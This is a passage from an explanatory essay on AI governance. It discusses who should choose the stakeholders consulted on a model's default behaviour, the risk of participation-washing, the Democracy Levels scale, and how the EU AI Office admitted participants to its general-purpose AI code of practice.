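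This regress does little harm if people who start from different positions would choose the same rule. In the Pittsburgh food project, even the donors mostly agreed that donors should have the least say. Everyone there understood the task and one another's roles, so agreement was probably easier than it would be for a general-purpose model. But a developer could check for such agreement by asking several groups, each chosen in a different way, who should decide a question, before asking anyone to answer it. If the groups disagreed, somebody would still have to choose which group's view to follow.

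The developer is the obvious candidate to select the stakeholders. Its staff understand the model and can act faster than a legislature. Many people also think a company should be free to choose its own advisers as long as it obeys the law and its customers can leave. A newspaper, for example, doesn't hold a vote on its editorial line, and readers who dislike that line can buy another paper. Some of them, following Milton Friedman, add that companies do the most good by seeking profit for their shareholders.

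Ovadya and colleagues answer that profit-seeking serves society only when companies bear the costs they impose on others, which usually requires effective government action. Switching to a competitor is also difficult when a model is built into a phone or an employer's software. The argument for letting the developer select is strong for matters such as tone, where the people affected are mostly customers, but weak for impersonation, where the victims may have no contract with the developer and no realistic legal claim. A developer that can guess how each group will answer can also choose the group likely to give the answer it wants.

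A government can speak for people who are not customers and can force a developer to comply, and voters can remove it. Jauhar and colleagues suggest that legislation could define who counts as a stakeholder, since otherwise a project's managers decide. But a model's defaults also affect people outside the legislature's jurisdiction, and laws take time. Governments also have their own interests, and Ovadya and colleagues warn that politicians may use control over AI to entrench themselves. A new government can also change the criteria, as when the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity from its framework.

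An independent body would have less to gain from any particular result. Ovadya and colleagues describe outside organisations that run deliberations for a developer, much as specialist firms supply election systems. But whoever appoints and pays these organisations can influence them. A developer could reduce its influence by committing several years' funding in advance and letting universities, unions and consumer groups nominate the members, though it would still have to choose which groups nominate.

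The remaining option is a published rule that outsiders can contest. Before a consultation, the developer would say who is eligible and why, and how anyone left out can object. Of the four options, this one requires the least of whoever chooses first, because the developer wouldn't have to be neutral if other people could correct the rule. However, objecting takes time and money, so well-organised groups would do it most, and people who will become victims of fraud next year don't know that they should object. Somebody also has to judge the objections, but that person needs only enough authority to settle particular complaints, which is easier to arrange than a perfectly neutral chooser.

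### Whether participants have any power

Selecting stakeholders fairly does little good if the developer then ignores them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of involvement to make its decisions look legitimate. For instance, city officials may require a public workshop before they approve a building, but the planners can treat it as a formality and do what they already intended. Making consultation compulsory may therefore lead to more participation-washing.

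Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label photographs to prove to a website that they are human are doing work, usually unpaid and often without knowing its purpose. In consultation, an organisation asks for opinions in short projects but makes no lasting commitment. Participation as justice is a long partnership that benefits both sides, and Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company selling AI can offer one. They also point out that a company may pay for consultation early on and then expect to sell the product, at little extra cost, in new places that the people it consulted know no better than anyone else does.

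Participants can improve a product without gaining any power. *Power to the People?* (2022) gives the example of large American companies that involved office workers in designing technology in the 1970s and 1980s. The products got better, but the process was unlikely to empower the workers. Similarly, the lower bias of the model that Anthropic trained on the public's rules is evidence that the public had good ideas, but not of who was in control.

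A simple test for participation-washing is to ask what the developer would have done if the participants had advised the opposite. The Democracy Levels, which Ovadya and colleagues modelled on the scale for self-driving cars, make this test more precise. The table applies them to a panel asked whether a model may write in a real person's name.

| Level | Power of the participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
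| L0 | None | The developer writes the rule alone |
| L1 | They inform the decision | The panel makes recommendations, and the developer uses them as it likes |
| L2 | Their decision takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | The panel writes the rule, and the developer can reject it only on published grounds |
| L3 | Their decision is binding if it is feasible | The developer must train the next model on the panel's rule |
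| L4 | Set events also start a binding process automatically | Every major new model triggers a panel |
| L5 | They also govern the process | Democratic bodies decide when panels meet and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment with the American public between L0 and L1, although Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. Meta's Community Forums are at L1, and OpenAI's collective alignment presumably would be too, because OpenAI's staff decided which proposals to adopt. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, but only L1 when it advises on general policy.

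A high level doesn't make a process good. The Oversight Board can make binding decisions about individual posts, but Meta did not design the board to represent its users. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the organisation can keep its promise, and whether the public trusts the result. They warn that giving binding power to a badly run process can lock in a bad decision.

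Organisations can also exploit the scale. A developer could reach L3 by letting a panel make a binding decision about emoji use while keeping every important question for itself. L4 makes this harder for the subjects it covers, but someone still chooses those subjects. L5 hands over the power to design the process, but the regress remains because someone has to set up the first institutions.

### How the EU admitted stakeholders to its code of practice

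The European Union had to solve these problems when it drew up a code of practice for general-purpose models. The code explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, such as those on copyright and the most serious risks, but it doesn't set a model's default behaviour. Its drafting is a rare case in which a public authority published its rules for admitting stakeholders.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) gave applicants until 25 August 2024, less than four weeks after it opened. Organisations had to join the EU's register of lobbyists, and each kind of applicant had to meet different conditions.

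| Applicant | Link to the EU | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Existing or planned operations | Meet the AI Act's definition of a provider |
| Product builders and other industry bodies | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest in the code |
| Academics and independent experts | None | Expertise in at least one of its topics |
| Civil society and rightsholders' organisations | A presence in the EU | A legitimate interest, and evidence that they represent an affected group |

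The AI Office combined two criteria, being affected and having knowledge. It also asked for representativeness, by which it meant speaking for a group, such as writers, rather than resembling the population. Campaign groups faced the strictest test. They had to be present in Europe already and show whom they spoke for, while a company could qualify with plans to enter the European market. Ordinary citizens could join the drafting only if they were experts. A separate consultation was open to all interested stakeholders, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports more than 430 responses.

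Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting in September 2024. They joined four working groups and commented on drafts that the groups' chairs and vice-chairs wrote. The AI Office had chosen the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who volunteered, based on their expertise, their ability to run such a process and their freedom from conflicts of interest. Nobody was paid, which makes taking part much harder for a charity with two employees than for a large company.

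Participants admitted to the process did not all have equal access. In each round, developers also had private workshops with the chairs. The AI Office said it held these because the code was mainly addressed to developers, and promised to share the minutes with everyone. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, other participants never received them. These participants had to submit questions through an app, usually only got answers to the ten most popular, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing that only minor changes were still possible. Google, by contrast, complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers.

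Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, relied partly on anonymous insiders but also obtained lobbying papers. In these, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change, and the timing suggests but doesn't prove that the companies caused it. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025) protested that the same draft had also made measures against child sexual abuse material voluntary. The final code was more of a compromise. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, quoted Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright and that developers had won "important concessions".

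On the Democracy Levels, all participants were at L1, because they could only inform the chairs. Developers also had power that the levels don't measure. The code was voluntary and would have achieved little if the largest companies had refused to sign. A process can therefore give everyone the same formal role and still favour those who can refuse the outcome.

Outsiders did have ways to object. Euronews (2025) reported in June that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were taking a complaint about the consultants who supported the drafting to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the code. An MEP later complained that the finished code seemed to differ from the AI Act. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*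 describes how she asked the Commission for a clearer explanation. Both complaints came after the relevant choices had been made, so they were a weaker check than a right to object before the drafting began.

The AI Act's Advisory Forum, a standing group of stakeholders, has a more even structure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum's members elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one from a digital-rights organisation to represent non-commercial views and one from an AI company to represent commercial views. Under the AI Act, however, the Commission chooses the members.
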